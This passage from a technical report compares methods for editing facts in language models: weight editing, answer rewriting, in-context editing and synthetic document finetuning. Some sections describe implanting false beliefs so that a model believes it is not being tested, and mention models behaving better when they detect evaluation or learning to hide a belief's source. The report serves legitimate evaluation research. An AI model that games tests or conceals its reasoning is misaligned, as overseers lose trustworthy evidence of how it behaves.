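The older weight-editing methods, which tie a fact to a single position in the text, also do poorly on long answers. *DynEdit* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides a long target answer into overlapping windows and concentrates on the words that the unedited model predicts least well, which tend to be names, dates and places. On 1,000 false passages, the overlap between Llama 3's answers and the target text (measured by BLEU, from 0 to 100) was 20.1 before editing, 25.0 with MEMIT and 91.6 with DynEdit.

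DynEdit's model reproduced the passages better than it answered questions about them. On questions about details, its word overlap with the correct answers was only 46.9, although that was about twice MEMIT's 22.6. Every method got worse as the number of edits to the same model rose, and Fu and colleagues tested only up to about 32. DynEdit also requires the user to write the whole new answer in advance, whereas postEdit's editor needs only the changed fact.

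### Whether the model believes it

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of how deeply different methods implant a fact. Its measurable definition of "belief" is that the model applies the fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from believable news, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model would use this fact unprompted, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the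 ovens wear out. Another model then classified each response as fitting the false fact or the true one.

AlphaEdit largely failed these tests, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the others. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because each fact came with several paragraphs of background that the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits. AlphaEdit does better with the isolated triples its developers designed it for, but facts that matter to a firm often have consequences too.

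Prompting did much better on related tasks. The researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. The model then applied the fact in its code and estimates, but often abandoned it when a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Much the same happened when the model was told to answer from common sense and first principles.

Synthetic document finetuning did best. It works in three steps:

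1. A language model writes a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, then about 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers.
2. The researchers add 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these measures, the model brings up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.
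3. They finetune the model on the whole collection, as if it were reading more of its original training text.

Models trained this way used the new fact in calculations only distantly related to it and usually defended it in debate, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent. The main exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations. A standard classifier labelled both prompted and finetuned facts as true. A stricter one, trained partly on implanted facts, still distinguished most of them from real facts, failing only on some of the most plausible.

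The weak results for AlphaEdit suggest that a model learns less from a small repair to a few matrices than from thousands of documents that use the fact in different ways. They don't show a limit on weight changes in general, because synthetic document finetuning also changes the weights.

Rewriting a model's answers corrects what users read but doesn't change what the model has learned, so it doesn't help when the model has to act on the new fact. For example, after postEdit replaces 350°F with 450°F in an answer, the base model would still program the oven for 350°F.

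Some alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves well) require the model itself to believe the new fact. A model may behave better because it has noticed that it is being tested, so researchers may want it to believe that it isn't. Rewriting its replies afterwards would only change the record of how it behaved.

Synthetic document finetuning can serve this purpose, but it needs a new training run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that believes any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, and put each document's fact in the tag before it. They also included true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat tagged facts as false, and ordinary requests with an empty or irrelevant tag.

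A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag as its source. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the original model succeeded only 9% of the time. It often didn't follow the fact at all, and when it did, it usually named the prompt as the source. Training on 100 facts raised the success rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rate was lower on false facts from two public datasets, so it may also be lower for facts that researchers write themselves.

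The tag still produced weaker belief than separate finetuning for each fact, especially when a user pushed back. Further reinforcement learning narrowed the gap by rewarding the model for using the fact and never citing the tag. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may have taught the model to hide the source without believing the fact any more deeply. In their first alignment tests, the tag didn't work clearly better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt. They regard the method as a research tool and don't recommend it for models in public use.

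### Running costs and delay

Rewriting adds a search of the edit memory and a call to the editor for every answer. The search takes little compute, and most of the overhead comes from the editor. A seven-billion-parameter editor like postEdit's takes up about 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, and when an edit applies to the question, it has to write the whole answer again.

The delay may bother users more than the cost. Chatbots usually show each word as the model writes it, but postEdit's editor can't start until the answer is finished. Suppose the base model writes 50 tokens a second and the answer is 500 tokens long. A user who could otherwise start reading almost at once must wait at least ten seconds. If the editor writes at the same speed, an in-scope answer is complete after about 20 seconds. An out-of-scope answer takes ten seconds plus the short time the editor needs to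 read it and output "retain".

A firm could reduce this delay by filtering on the question alone and streaming the answer immediately when no stored edit seems relevant. If 2% of questions were in scope, an accurate filter would remove the wait for nearly all the others, but it would miss answers that mention an edited fact in passing. The editor could also output a list of replacements instead of the whole answer, which would take far fewer tokens. Or the system could check and release one sentence at a time, but the editor would then have to approve each sentence without the context of the next.

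Weight editing takes computing time once per edit, while rewriting takes it for every answer. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of editing times for long answers, MEMIT took 10.75 seconds and DynEdit 24.36 seconds, each using about 35 GB of memory on one graphics processor. If an editor model used one second of processor time per answer, it would have used more time than MEMIT after 11 answers. For a popular service with a handful of stable facts, weight editing clearly takes less computing time.

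Editing weights also requires work not counted in those seconds. Before its first edit, MEMIT needs statistics from about 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. After each round of edits, the firm should test the model on unrelated work, because the damage can appear anywhere. A firm that now uses a closed model would also have to switch to an open one and run it, which could cost far more than an editor and might produce worse answers.

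Synthetic document finetuning takes much more work at the start, because each fact or set of facts requires tens of thousands of documents and a training run. After that, answers need no extra computation. In-context editing needs no training or second model, and its answers can still stream normally, but the base model has to process a longer prompt each time.

### Keeping the new fact private

A firm that uses postEdit with a closed model sends the provider its users' questions but not its edits. GPT-4 writes the editor's training examples, but the firm can keep its own facts out of them by training the editor on a public dataset, as Song and colleagues did, and adding its private edits to the memory afterwards. Later turns of a conversation can still reveal an edit if the history sent to the provider includes rewritten answers.

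Running an edited open model in-house gives stronger privacy, because no provider sees the questions either. But the firm risks exposing its edits if it shares the edited weights. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the difference between the old and new weights to identify more than 99% of the edited subjects on Llama 3 8B with CounterFact edits.

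The attacker needs the weights from before and after the edit, knowledge of the editing method, and a list of candidates that includes the right subjects and relations. If a firm publishes an edited version of an open model, anyone can download both sets of weights. A firm that keeps the edited model on its own servers doesn't expose its weights this way. Mixing decoys into the update can hide the real subjects with little loss of editing quality.

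An edit memory stores every fact in plain text, so anyone who steals the file can read all of them. It needs the same protection as any other confidential database.

### Removing the old fact and undoing an edit

Some people edit a model to remove something from it, such as a person's address. ROME and MEMIT are poor tools for this. Holmov and colleagues found evidence that these methods suppress the old fact without removing it from the model. The researchers looked for weights that many different edits depend on and trained a single mask that sets those weights to zero. The mask zeroed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer.

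The same mask also worked on edits it hadn't been trained on. Across three models, it made the old object more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of ROME edits and 70% to 78% of MEMIT edits. The model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases. Someone with the edited weights and a suitable mask could therefore recover many of the old facts. The tests didn't cover AlphaEdit or synthetic document finetuning.

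Rewriting doesn't remove the old fact from the base model either. postEdit hides it only from users whose answers pass through the editor, and anyone who can query the base model directly will still get it.

Rewriting answers is much easier to undo than editing weights. Deleting an entry from the edit memory restores the original answers from the next question on and leaves the other entries unchanged. The memory is also a readable list, so a new employee can see which facts are currently applied.

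A firm can undo its only weight edit by restoring a saved copy of the original weights. Removing one edit from the middle of a long series is harder. Each later edit was made to weights that already included the unwanted one, so subtracting it may disrupt the later edits. The safest method is to return to the original weights, apply the remaining edits again as a batch, and repeat the tests for damage. With synthetic document finetuning, a firm that trained a separate LoRA adapter (the thin added matrices) for one fact can remove that adapter. If one adapter holds many facts, the firm has to train a new one without the unwanted documents.

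### Which method suits which case

In-context editing is a third option, and it is often better than the other two when the new fact can be shared with the base model's owner. No experiment has compared all these methods on the same cases, so the recommendations below are judgements based on the available evidence.

| Situation | Best option | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model, and facts that its owner must not see | Rewriting | Delay, and weak reasoning from the new fact |
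| A closed model, and facts that its owner may see | In-context editing | The model may refuse the fact or abandon it when challenged |
| Approved wording that must stay the same apart from the changed fact | Rewriting | The editor may miss or invent details in long answers |
| A few stable facts in a model that runs offline | Weight editing, in one batch | The model may repeat the fact without being able to use it |
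| Thousands of facts that change every week | An edit memory, with in-context editing or rewriting | The retriever can pick the wrong edit |
| Answers that must start to appear at once | In-context editing, or weight editing for a few facts | Longer prompts, or possible damage to the model |
| An assistant that books, buys or sends things | In-context editing before the task starts | The model's owner sees the fact |
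| A test in which the model must believe a false fact | Synthetic document finetuning | A training run for each set of facts, and weak belief in absurd ones |
| A fact that the firm may have to withdraw at short notice | Rewriting or in-context editing | Earlier answers may still contain it |
| An old fact that must not remain in the model | None of these methods | ROME, MEMIT and rewriting can all leave it recoverable |
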